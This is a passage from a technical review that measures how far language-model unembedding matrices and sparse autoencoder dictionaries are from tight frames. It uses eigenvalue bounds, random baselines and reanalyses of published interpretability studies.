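The random baseline is more informative than that limit. If the rows were random and of equal length, the smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.81 times the mean for a matrix the size of Pythia-70M's unembedding and 0.51 times the mean for one the size of Pythia-6.9B's, with the other models in between. In all ten models, the average of the smallest 5% of eigenvalues, relative to the mean, is below the smallest random eigenvalue, so the unembeddings are further from tight than random rows of equal length. Unequal lengths would also spread out the random eigenvalues, so a stricter comparison would give the random rows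 the same lengths as the real ones.

Less complete data suggest a wider gap in other models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists the 20 largest singular values of several stored output matrices. For Gemma-2-2B, the first is 410, the second 107 and the twentieth about 32. The first may mostly reflect the offset. Centring subtracts a rank-one term from S, so the largest centred eigenvalue cannot fall below the second-largest original one, and the smallest cannot rise. The ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue after centring is therefore at least (107/32)², or about 11, compared with about 1.5 for a matrix of the same shape with random rows. Including the gain could change this figure. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first two singular values are 21.8 and 11.4, so the leading direction is less dominant than in Gemma-2-2B.

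GPT-2's shared matrix has a similar pattern after centring. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) found about 10 to 30 singular values well above a much flatter bulk, and describes the matrix as a few strong directions plus isotropic noise. The paper supports this by matching the bulk to a curve from random matrix theory, but it computed that curve from the covariance of the same matrix. With 65 rows per dimension, a curve computed this way would nearly reproduce a spectrum of any shape, so the match is not evidence that the bulk is isotropic.

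### Effective rank and performance

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a looser unembedding makes a model worse. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models in the style of OLMo, an open language model, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step), weight decay, learning rate and final learning rate. They then computed the effective rank of each model's unembedding from its singular values, as a percentage of d.

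Models with higher effective rank tended to have lower loss, though there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. For the uncentred rows, an effective rank of 40% implies a frame-bound ratio B/A of at least 62, and 80% implies at least 6.9. The rows of a random matrix of the same shape would have a ratio of about 1.4. Models with very different frame bounds can therefore predict text about equally well.

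Training settings explain much of the association. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank, while the loss first fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches and push many rows in similar directions. Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, but it worsened the loss of the smallest models. Lowering the learning rate to only 10% of its peak, instead of to 1% or 0, raised both effective rank and loss.

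The table shows rank correlations with loss on the training distribution, before and after controlling for model size and training settings.

| Measure of the unembedding | Correlation with loss | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Mean cosine | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| Partition-function isotropy score | −0.24 | −0.28 |

Only the isotropy score's correlation remained statistically significant after the controls, and adding the score to a model that already included size, compute and token count explained just 3% more of the variance. On code from outside the training distribution, its correlation after controls fell to −0.16 and was no longer significant. Effective rank did not reliably predict performance after fine-tuning either. The clearest exception was quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision and reduced performance much more in the most collapsed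 small models than in the others.

These results show that the measures are poor predictors, but they don't rule out an effect of geometry. If batch size changes the geometry and the geometry changes the loss, controlling for batch size also removes that effect. The models tested are far smaller than those in current use, and effective rank responded less to batch size in the larger models tested.

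The shift ambiguity may account for part of the variation in effective rank. Models with low effective rank generally had high mean cosines, as rows with a large shared offset would. Weak weight decay could produce such an offset, because the loss gradients do not push the mean row back towards zero. But the offset would have to be very large to explain the results alone. With 384 dimensions and an otherwise flat spectrum, it lowers effective rank to 80% of its maximum only if it accounts for about 78% of the rows' squared length, and to 40% only if it accounts for about 98%. Repeating the calculation on centred rows would show how much of the variation comes from the offset.

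### The partition-function isotropy score

The isotropy score in the table comes from earlier work on word vectors. For a unit vector c, the partition function is

Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(c·wᵢ).

The score is the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, where c ranges over the eigenvectors of S. It lies between 0 and 1, and higher values are supposed to indicate more isotropic rows. The score was close to 0.5 in most of the 108 models and changed mainly with weight decay.

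The exponential in the score makes it depend on the length of the rows, although Kulkarni and colleagues call it independent of magnitude, so it does not measure the frame-bound ratio B/A. Suppose that centred rows of length 1 in 512 dimensions have 10% of their variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly, and that their components are roughly normally distributed. B/A is then 57, yet the score is 0.95. Making every row four times as long leaves B/A at 57 but lowers the score to 0.46.

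The score also depends on the offset, which is the mean of the rows. If the mean has length 0.7, the score is about 0.5 even when the centred rows are perfectly tight. Weight decay limits both the row lengths and the offset, so it could raise the score without making the centred rows any tighter.

### Low rank and late degradation in Pythia

Earlier claims that low rank harms models were based mostly on the Pythia family. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tracked the singular values of Pythia unembeddings through training. In models with fewer than 410 million parameters, the spectrum gradually flattened until it was nearly uniform. One singular value then abruptly became dominant, at about the time performance began to decline. Larger models had more stable spectra. Later papers attributed the decline to low rank.

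To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M, except that its attention and MLP blocks ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply, but neither happened in the new model. Another version, trained on 8 billion tokens with small batches, ended with much lower effective rank and still showed no late rise in loss.

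Low rank is therefore not sufficient to cause the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues also conclude that it is not necessary, but showing this would require a model that deteriorates while its rank stays high, which their comparison doesn't include. The speed of the collapse may matter, since it was abrupt in Pythia and gradual in the low-rank OLMo model.

They also found a much larger top singular value in Pythia-14M than in their own models. A growing offset could explain this. It would dominate the uncentred spectrum and could cause the rounding problems that Stollenwerk and colleagues describe. This is a conjecture, because no one has reported the centred spectrum through the decline.

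### Token frequencies and the weakest directions

Token frequencies give a theoretical reason to expect an uneven spectrum. By Zipf's law, the k-th most common token has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k^α, with α close to 1. In *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings*, Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) study the sum Σ pₖvₖvₖᵀ, which weights each token by its frequency pₖ. They assume that the token vectors vₖ have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal. If the vectors were exactly orthogonal, the eigenvalues of the sum would be the token frequencies. For nearly orthogonal vectors, they derive the same power-law decay in the leading eigenvalues, followed by a flat floor made up of the many rare tokens.

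This weighted operator must be loose, however the vectors are arranged. Take 50,000 tokens with frequencies exactly proportional to 1/k and any unit vectors in 768 dimensions:

1. The most common token has a frequency of 0.088, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 0.088.
2. At least 668 dimensions are orthogonal to the vectors of the 100 most common tokens. Only the other tokens, with a total frequency of 0.545, contribute there.
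3. The average eigenvalue in those dimensions is at most 0.545/668, or 0.00082, and the smallest eigenvalue overall cannot exceed this.
4. B/A is therefore at least 107.

The decay comes from the weights pₖ, not from the directions of the vectors. The same vectors could form a tight frame if every token were weighted equally, as in the ordinary frame operator of the unembedding. The derivation therefore describes the token vectors a model encounters in running text and doesn't predict B/A for the unembedding. The experiments Huang and colleagues report concern MLP layers, so they don't test the derivation on the unembedding.

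Token frequency still affects the unweighted spectrum. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed one singular direction at a time and found that those at both ends of the spectrum had the most influence on frequent tokens. Xu's results agree for the weak end. The weakest 5% of directions accounted for 7 to 11 times as large a share of the squared distance between two tokens when the tokens were drawn by frequency as when they were drawn uniformly from the vocabulary.

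These weak directions matter for prediction. In the final hidden states for 1,024 web texts, Xu replaced the component in the weakest 5% of directions with an average value. This changed the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The loss rose by 0.17 to 1.23 nats, depending on the model (a rise of 0.69 nats halves the geometric mean probability of the correct token).

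S gives equal weight to every pair of tokens, and nearly all pairs consist of tokens that are implausible in the context. The softmax depends mostly on the few plausible candidates, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". A direction can separate those candidates well even if the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along it. A small A therefore doesn't mean that the model makes little use of the direction. Removing the weakest 20% of directions from the unembedding raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing the same number of random directions.

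## Sparse autoencoder dictionaries: the measurements so far

The atoms of a sparse autoencoder, unlike the rows of an unembedding matrix, need no centring, because adding the same vector to every atom changes the reconstructions. Anyone with the decoder weights can therefore compute a dictionary's frame bounds in one step, but few people seem to have published them. The most direct comparison of a trained dictionary with tight or nearly tight alternatives uses an image model. The values below for language models are calculated from related measurements.

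### A vision dictionary against two references

DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, cuts each image into patches and computes an activation vector of 768 numbers for each patch. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 atoms on these vectors from 1.4 million images. The autoencoder reconstructs each vector from about eight atoms and explains over 88% of the variance.

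Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with two reference sets of the same size. One consists of random unit vectors, and the other approximates a Grassmannian frame, which has the lowest possible coherence. No formula gives such a frame at this size, so they searched for an approximation numerically, which took six hours on one A100 graphics processor. The approximation has a coherence of 0.0659, about 1.8 times the Welch bound and a third of the typical value for random vectors.

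The trained dictionary is further from ideal than either reference. Most of its atoms are still nearly orthogonal, but the distribution of cosines has a flatter peak and heavier tails. Some atoms form tight clusters, and others come in nearly opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. The singular values also fall faster than in either reference. B/A is 1.87 for random vectors at this size, so the trained value should be higher, but Fel and colleagues show the spectrum only as a curve.

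They conclude that training moved the dictionary away from the Grassmannian ideal. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that the trained dictionary is looser than random unit vectors. They used those vectors as a substitute for the dictionary's starting point, which probably wasn't isotropic. To get similar atoms from run to run, the training method requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 128,000 cluster centres). These averages inherit the activations' mean and preferred directions, so the dictionary may have been loose before training began. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't have this constraint, so their atoms can point in any direction.

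### Atoms that serve the same task

Fel and colleagues also examined which atoms matter for image classification, segmentation (labelling each region of an image) and depth estimation. They scored each atom by multiplying its average activation by its alignment with the weights of a linear readout for the task. The 100 highest-scoring atoms for each task overlapped more with one another than 100 randomly chosen atoms did, and their singular values fell faster, especially for segmentation and depth. Each task therefore draws mainly on atoms that share a small number of directions.

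Some of this overlap comes from how the atoms were selected, because atoms that align with the same readout direction share a component. In a random dictionary of this size the effect would be small. The 100 atoms most aligned with a single direction would have a mean cosine of about 0.012 with each other, while the typical size of a cosine between random atoms is 0.036. The effect could be larger in a dictionary that is crowded in some directions. Repeating the selection with random readout weights would measure the effect.

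Atoms that fire together tend only weakly to point in similar directions. Across pairs of atoms, Fel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between co-activation and inner product, so one accounts for only 8% of the variance in the other. The eigenvalues of the co-activation matrix decline smoothly, without the gaps that would appear if the atoms fired in separate groups.

Even the weak correlation of 0.28 may be an artefact. Fel and colleagues point out in a footnote that summing the product of co-activation and inner product over every pair gives approximately the total squared length of the activations, which is always positive. This doesn't guarantee a positive correlation, because a correlation also subtracts the product of the two averages, but it is a good reason not to treat the result as evidence that co-activation shapes the dictionary.

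### Eigenvalues of language-model dictionaries

A literature search found no frame-bound ratio, stable rank or effective rank for any released language-model dictionary. Developers usually evaluate their releases in other ways. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its Qwen3 dictionaries on how well they reconstruct activations, how well the model performs with the reconstructions, and whether a chosen feature can make the model refuse requests.

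Two studies do report how the eigenvalues decay. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They treated the 2,304-dimensional atoms for Gemma-2-2b as a cloud of points and computed the eigenvalues of its covariance. The 100 largest eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 but only −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24.

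These exponents give lower bounds on B/A. At layer 12, the exponent of −0.47 makes the first eigenvalue 100^0.47 = 8.7 times the hundredth. The smallest eigenvalue is no larger than the hundredth, so B/A is at least about 8.7. Li and colleagues subtracted the mean atom, but the bound also holds for the ordinary B/A, which uses the uncentred atoms. The same calculation gives 3.0 for layer 0 and 3.2 for layer 24. All three bounds rely on the fitted line, not on the eigenvalues themselves.

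A random dictionary of 16,384 atoms, the size Li and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, has a B/A of 4.84. Only the layer-12 limit exceeds this. But at all three layers, the strongest directions are more uneven than in a random dictionary, whose first eigenvalue is only about 1.12 times its hundredth.

Li and colleagues left out the smaller eigenvalues, which drop abruptly, because they attribute the drop to the limited number of points. That makes sense for estimating a distribution the atoms might have come from. But the frame bounds describe the dictionary's actual atoms, so the drop lowers A and raises B/A. Extending the fitted line to all 2,304 eigenvalues would be unreliable. At layer 0, it would give a Φ of 1.10, tighter than the 1.14 for random atoms.

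In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) trained their own dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 atoms on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b. They used TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest latents for each input. The fitted exponents ranged from −0.72 to −0.54, and the decay was less steep in larger dictionaries. The following calculations assume that the fits cover all 2,304 eigenvalues and that −0.72 belongs to the smallest dictionary and −0.54 to the largest.

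If the eigenvalues followed these power laws exactly, Φ would be 8.1 for the smallest dictionary and 2.6 for the largest, and B/A would be about 260 and 65. But the fits have an R² of about 0.92, and Φ depends heavily on how the largest eigenvalues depart from the fitted line. If the logarithms of the eigenvalues had a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, Φ would be only 1.7 and 1.4. A power law would fit such a spectrum with an R² of about 0.82, so the real spectra probably lie between these two shapes.

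A firmer lower bound on B/A uses only the spread of the eigenvalues. The exponent and the R² together determine the standard deviation of the log eigenvalues, and the largest and smallest log eigenvalues must be at least two standard deviations apart. B/A is therefore at least 4.4 for the smallest dictionary and 3.1 for the largest.

A power-law fit alone isn't evidence of learned structure, because the same procedure applied to 16,384 random atoms would give an exponent of about −0.33, though with an R² of only 0.74. Peter and Søgaard also overstate the effect when they describe a small number of directions as capturing most of the variance. Even under the steepest fit, capturing half of the variance takes about 270 directions.

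The table lists the calculated values, with random baselines in brackets. It includes the limit calculated earlier for Wang and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B attention-output dictionary.

| Dictionary | Atoms | Calculated Φ (random) | Calculated B/A (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 12, Li and colleagues | 16,384 | – | at least 8.7 (4.8) |
| Gemma-2-2b, layer 0, Li and colleagues | 16,384 | – | at least 3.0 (4.8) |
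| Gemma-2-2b, second layer, Peter and Søgaard | 16,384 | 1.7 to 8.1 (1.14) | at least 4.4 (4.8) |
| Gemma-2-2b, second layer, Peter and Søgaard | 65,536 | 1.4 to 2.6 (1.04) | at least 3.1 (2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 attention output, Wang and colleagues | 10,371 live | – | at least 95 (19) |

The calculations suggest that these dictionaries are looser than random ones, though the evidence is weak for layer 0. They don't show how much looser, because nearly all the B/A values are lower bounds.

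### Clusters and near-duplicates

The mean squared cosine between atoms would give Φ directly, but most of the overlap statistics available for language models describe close neighbours and can't be converted to Φ.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for clusters in published dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For Mistral-7B, it links any two atoms with a cosine of at least 0.5 and treats each connected group as a cluster. It then counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance within each cluster of more than three atoms. The median cluster has 1.67 atoms per component in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2.

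Mutually orthogonal atoms would give ratios between 1.25 and 1.5, because subtracting the mean removes one dimension and stopping at 80% removes more. The Mistral-7B clusters are therefore only slightly flatter than unrelated atoms would be. The existence of the clusters is stronger evidence that their atoms are related, since a cosine of 0.5 almost never occurs by chance in thousands of dimensions.

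Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of language-model dictionaries and found more near-duplicates among dominant features, the ones that contribute the largest share of the total activation. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently firing features supply 7.8% of the activation on each input. S counts every atom once, so these duplicates have little effect on it, but they would affect a usage-weighted frame operator more.

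Clusters also exist at a much larger scale. Li and colleagues grouped the features of a layer-12 dictionary by whether they fired in the same 256-token stretches of text. Features for code and mathematics formed one group. A classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better than from random directions. With 16,000 atoms, even a weak relationship can be highly significant, so this result is compatible with the weak correlation in DINOv2, especially since Fel and colleagues counted features as co-active only when they fired on the same patch.

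### How the training method changes the overlaps

The training method can also affect the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares several methods on vision models and finds that standard sparse autoencoders have cosines sharply peaked at zero. Autoencoders based on matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, have a broader distribution. Random vectors also have a sharp peak, so the peak doesn't prove tightness. But if the methods use the same activations, the difference between their distributions can't come from the network.

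Language-model dictionaries also differ by training method, though the available score is hard to interpret. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a dictionary's stability as the largest quantile at which its coherence stays below 1/(2K − 1), where K is the number of active latents. On Gemma-2-2B activations from Wikipedia, stability was 39% for TopK, 86% for ReLU and 98% for JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

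Much of that gap may reflect K rather than the atoms. The TopK dictionaries have K = 50, so their coherence must stay below 1/99, or 0.0101. If the quantile refers to the absolute cosines of all pairs, random unit vectors would score 37% in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions and 45% in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584. The TopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B scored 49%, so by this measure the TopK atoms look much like random directions. The score can't be converted into a frame bound, because Hu and colleagues measure angles with an inner product adapted to the activations.

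When latents are restricted to positive values, a property that can vary in two directions, such as brightness, needs two opposite atoms. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes this restriction and cites a 2025 finding that trained dictionaries often contain nearly opposite atoms. Such pairs raise the coherence to almost 1 but hardly affect tightness. If all 32,000 atoms of the DINOv2 dictionary came in exactly opposite pairs with random directions, the dictionary would be as tight as one with 16,000 random atoms. B/A would be 2.4 instead of 1.87, and Φ would be 1.05 instead of 1.02.

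Some methods fix part of the dictionary in advance. In the sparse autoencoders of Korznikov and others, atoms could barely move from their random starting directions, so the dictionaries must have stayed close to the random baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts each atom to a few randomly chosen coordinates and trains the values there. If those values have equal size and random signs, the mean squared cosine is still 1/d, so the expected Φ is the same as for unrestricted random atoms and the dictionary is no looser on average, though training can then change Φ.

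In one of Mendoza-Smith's control experiments, the frame-bound ratio B/A is infinite by construction. The experiment used Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and 4,096 atoms. Mendoza-Smith divided the coordinates into separate blocks of 200 and confined each atom to one block. Only two blocks fit into 512 coordinates, so no atom uses the remaining 112. Φ is therefore at least 512/400 = 1.28.

This dictionary recovered 83% of the model's performance, where 0% is the performance with the activation deleted and 100% is the performance with it intact. The version with freely chosen random coordinates recovered 90%. This dictionary also had more dead features, 6.2% compared with 0.7%, which Mendoza-Smith attributes to the lack of variety in which coordinates the atoms use. The missing coordinates may explain part of the performance difference, because no combination of atoms can reconstruct how the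 activations vary along them.

A training loss can also penalise overlap between atoms directly. If the dictionary has at least as many unit atoms as dimensions, a strong enough penalty on the frame potential forces it towards a tight frame, whatever the activations are like. A low Φ would then reflect the penalty rather than the network. A penalty on only the largest cosines doesn't guarantee tightness, because Grassmannian frames, which minimise the largest absolute cosine, are not always tight.

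### Why trained dictionaries are loose

Fel and colleagues suggest that a dictionary has more atoms in the directions where activations vary most. Training minimises squared error, and mistakes along high-variance directions add the most to that error. The Llama attention-output dictionary fits this explanation well, since its live atoms lie almost entirely in the directions where the activations vary.

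Li and colleagues provide evidence both for and against it. They computed the average position of each Gemma atom among the principal directions of the activations, on a scale where isotropic atoms would average about 0.5. When they sorted the atoms by firing frequency, this average dipped towards the high-variance directions for about a third of them. But they found that the atoms' eigenvalues decay faster than those of the activations. If the atoms merely followed the activation covariance, their eigenvalues would decay at the same rate, or more slowly after the atoms were scaled to unit length. So something else must concentrate the atoms, unless the fitted slopes are misleading. A slope can be shallow even when one direction dominates, as one does in many residual streams.

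Clusters of related features are the obvious candidate, but their effect depends on size. Suppose that the atoms form groups of c, that the mean squared cosine within a group is ρ², and that different groups have random directions. Then

Φ ≈ 1 + (d/n)(1 + (c − 1)ρ²).

For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, groups of ten atoms with pairwise cosines of 0.5 raise Φ only from 1.02 to 1.08. Raising it to 2 would take groups of about 160. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, groups of about 25 would be enough, so small clusters raise Φ more in dictionaries with fewer atoms per dimension.

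Large, loose groups can have a much stronger effect. If half of the 16,384 atoms had a mean pairwise cosine of 0.02, the largest eigenvalue would be at least 165, or 23 times the average. The groups that Li and colleagues found for code and prose are about this large. A small positive mean cosine within such groups could explain more of the anisotropy than all the near-duplicates together, but checking this would require measuring those cosines.

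Some clustering may be a product of training. Zhang and Wang argue that a dictionary with more atoms than there are concepts must either leave atoms unused or represent some concepts more than once. He et al. suggest that a similar effect, feature splitting, explains why their 65,000-atom dictionaries for attention outputs recover model performance less reliably than their 16,000-atom ones. If so, the number of near-duplicates depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. The DINOv2 result has a comparable problem, because its atoms must be averages of activations and therefore follow the activation covariance.

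Uneven activation variance is the best-supported of these explanations for attention outputs. It seems insufficient for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2b, where large groups of weakly aligned atoms are the most plausible additional explanation. Opposite pairs and small clusters can't account for much looseness in wide dictionaries.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Comparing the learned dictionaries with the covariance-matched random atoms described earlier would show how much of their looseness the activations explain. The comparison should use the full spectrum, because the hundred largest eigenvalues barely constrain the lower frame bound A.

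To measure the effect of clusters, one could apply a separate random rotation to each cluster. This preserves every cosine within a cluster but removes any preferred direction that the clusters share. If Φ stayed high, the clusters themselves would be causing the looseness, and if it fell to the random baseline, the cause would be how they are arranged. Repeating the test with small and large clusters would show which scale matters. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public, so neither this test nor the covariance comparison requires new training.

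Testing the training method requires new dictionaries. One could train the same kind of autoencoder on artificial Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of the real activations. These vectors have no structure beyond their mean and covariance, so any extra looseness in the real dictionary must come from other structure in the activations. One could also train the autoencoder on data generated from a known tight dictionary whose features are independent and equally frequent. If it still learned a loose dictionary, the cause would be the training method. Comparing the atoms before the first training step with the trained atoms would show whether training makes a dictionary looser, which the comparison for DINOv2 leaves open.

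## How feature norms, usage and dead features change the reading

One dictionary can have several frame-bound ratios, because the frame operator S depends on how much weight each atom gets. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the atoms scaled to length 1. Every version of the operator in this section has the form

S_c = Σᵢ cᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

with weights cᵢ ≥ 0. If S uses the stored vectors, cᵢ is the squared length of atom i. Weighting by usage replaces that with the atom's mean squared activation, and leaving out dead features sets some weights to zero.

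Uneven weights have the same effect as a smaller dictionary. If the directions are random and unrelated to the weights, the expected normalised frame potential is

E[Φ] = 1 + (d − 1)/n_eff, where n_eff = (Σcᵢ)² / Σcᵢ².

With equal weights, n_eff = n and Φ has its ordinary random baseline, which is 1.14 for 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. If the weights fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, n_eff is only 64 and Φ is about 37, although the directions are still random. Each weighting therefore needs its own baseline, made from random directions with the same weights.

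### The length of an atom

Doubling the length of one vector of the 120-degree triangle changes the eigenvalues of S from 1.5 and 1.5 to 4.5 and 1.5. B/A rises from 1 to 3 and Φ from 1 to 1.25, although the three directions stay the same. If the longest atom is k times as long as the shortest, scaling all atoms to length 1 changes B/A by at most a factor of k².

Whether lengths carry information depends on the training loss. The usual rule, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes as standard practice, holds every decoder column at length 1. The alternative lets lengths vary but multiplies each latent's sparsity penalty by the length of its atom:

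mean squared error + 2λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ · (mean of zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the activation of latent i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, attributes this loss to 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues and shows that both rules have the same optima up to scaling. Doubling the length of an atom and halving its activations leaves both the reconstruction and the weighted penalty unchanged. Every solution of the second loss therefore belongs to a family of equally good solutions with the same directions and any lengths whatever, and one member of the family has unit atoms. The argument still holds with a ReLU encoder, because halving an encoder row and its bias halves the latent.

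The stored lengths in such a dictionary therefore have no fixed meaning, and neither does a B/A computed from them. Dividing each atom by its length and multiplying its activations by the same number removes the ambiguity. In a TopK autoencoder, this rescaling has to come after the k largest latents are selected, because it could otherwise change which ones are selected. The equivalence applies to optima, so real training runs under the two rules could still end with different directions. Dorrell concludes that the improvements Templeton and colleagues reported for the second loss must come from easier optimisation.

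Some losses do give the lengths a meaning. Dorrell also considers a loss that penalises the squared length of each atom plus the square of its total activation over the data. At the optimum, each atom's length equals its total activation. If a latent would have total activation t with a unit-length atom, its atom now has length √t and weight t in S. The stored vectors therefore give a usage-weighted operator without further calculation, though the weights are total activations instead of mean squares.

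### When rescaling alone can make a set tight

If the feature vectors can be rescaled freely, some choice of lengths might make the dictionary exactly tight. Kutyniok, Okoudjou and colleagues (2012), in *Scalable Frames*, call a frame scalable if multiplying each of its vectors by some non-negative number can produce a tight frame.

They show that, in the plane, rescaling fails only if some rotation of the axes puts all the vectors inside a pair of opposite open quadrants. Unit vectors at 0, 40 and 100 degrees don't fit, so they are scalable. Shortening the first to 0.94 and the second to 0.59 lowers their B/A from 1.59 to 1. The duplicated pair of vectors at 60 degrees from an earlier example does fit, and no choice of lengths can bring its B/A below 3.

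In higher dimensions, Kutyniok and colleagues give a test that uses a symmetric matrix Y with zero trace. If wᵀYw is positive for every atom w, no rescaling can make the set tight. A tight rescaling would have Σ cᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ = I for some non-negative weights cᵢ. Multiplying by Y and taking the trace would then give Σ cᵢwᵢᵀYwᵢ = 0, but this sum must be positive because every term is non-negative and some are positive. They also prove the converse, that such a Y exists for every frame that can't be rescaled to be tight.

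The test applies to the live atoms that Wang and colleagues trained on a Llama attention output. None had a cosine of 0.15 or more with the "dead subspace", so each has less than 2.3% of its squared length there. If that subspace has about 1,036 of the 4,096 dimensions, as assumed earlier, a tight frame would need 25% of its total squared length there. Let Y be 1/3,060 on the other 3,060 dimensions and −1/1,036 on the dead subspace. Its trace is zero and wᵀYw is positive for every live atom w, so the set is not scalable. By the same figures, no choice of lengths can bring B/A below about 14.

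Even random dictionaries are rarely scalable at realistic sizes. Chen, Kutyniok and colleagues (2014) prove in *Measures of scalability* that n random unit vectors uᵢ in d dimensions have zero probability of being scalable when n is below d(d + 1)/2, and a positive probability otherwise. This threshold is the dimension of the space of symmetric d-by-d matrices, and scalability requires some combination of the n matrices uᵢuᵢᵀ in that space to equal the identity. In four dimensions the threshold is 10, and about 60% of the random sets of 20 vectors in their experiment were scalable. In 768 and 2,304 dimensions it is 295,296 and about 2.66 million, so random dictionaries of 32,000 and 16,384 atoms, respectively, are far below it.

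A dictionary that isn't scalable may still become tighter when its features are reweighted. Casazza and Chen (2015) show in *Frame Scalings* that finding the weights with the lowest B/A is a convex problem, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The problem is equivalent to bringing S_c as close as possible to the identity, where distance is the largest deviation of any eigenvalue from 1. If the smallest achievable distance is δ, the best ratio is (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). This ratio depends only on the features' directions, so it separates looseness that changing their lengths could remove from looseness that would remain.

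The weights that minimise Φ can differ from those that minimise B/A. Casazza and Chen construct sets in which minimising the sum of squared deviations, which is equivalent to minimising Φ, gives some vectors a weight of zero and leaves a direction uncovered. One such set is (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.678, 0.678, 0.285). Dropping the third vector lowers Φ from 2.15 to 2.04 but makes B/A infinite.

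### Weighting atoms by usage

An atom that fires on one token in a million counts as much in S as one that fires on every third token. The usage-weighted frame operator corrects for this by weighting each atom by its mean squared activation:

U = Σᵢ E[zᵢ²] wᵢwᵢᵀ.

U does not depend on the length convention, since doubling an atom and halving its activations leaves E[zᵢ²]wᵢwᵢᵀ unchanged.

It is tempting to read U as the second moment of the autoencoder's output. Leaving out the decoder's bias, the reconstruction is r = Σ zᵢwᵢ, so

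E[rrᵀ] = U + Σ E[zᵢzⱼ] wᵢwⱼᵀ,

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different latents. The two matrices are certain to agree only if every such pair has a mean product of zero. Most sparse autoencoders have non-negative latents, and two non-negative latents have a mean product of zero only if they never fire together. In practice many pairs do.

U and E[rrᵀ] can differ greatly in tightness. Suppose two perpendicular atoms in the plane always fire together with strength 1. Then U is the identity, which is perfectly tight. But every reconstruction is the same vector (1, 1), so E[rrᵀ] has rank one and its B/A is infinite.

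Small overlaps also matter when many latents are active. If K latents fire with equal strength and their atoms have a mean cosine of c, the cross terms add (K − 1)c times the trace of U. With K = 64, a mean cosine of only 0.016 makes this addition as large as the trace of U.

Some training methods keep these cross terms. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the full matrix of mean products E[zᵢzⱼ] to adjust each decoder update. In one test with planted features, this raised the mean cosine between learned atoms and their targets from 0.167 to 0.480, although the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cross terms. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses binary latents that are independent given the input. Their matrix of mean products is a diagonal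 matrix of variances plus the outer product of the mean activations.

That decomposition suggests a better operator for comparison with activations, one that weights each wᵢwᵢᵀ by the variance of zᵢ instead of its mean square. If latents are uncorrelated across the data, this operator, Σ Var(zᵢ)wᵢwᵢᵀ, is exactly the covariance of the reconstruction. Using variances removes the part of the mismatch that comes from non-zero means. The two weights are almost equal for a latent that fires rarely, but the variance is half the mean square for one that fires half the time with constant strength.

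When the latents are uncorrelated and the reconstruction is good, the variance-weighted operator is close to the activation covariance. Activation covariances are often far from tight, so we should expect the usage-weighted B/A to be far above the unit-norm B/A. This difference may add no information about the atoms beyond what is already in the covariance.

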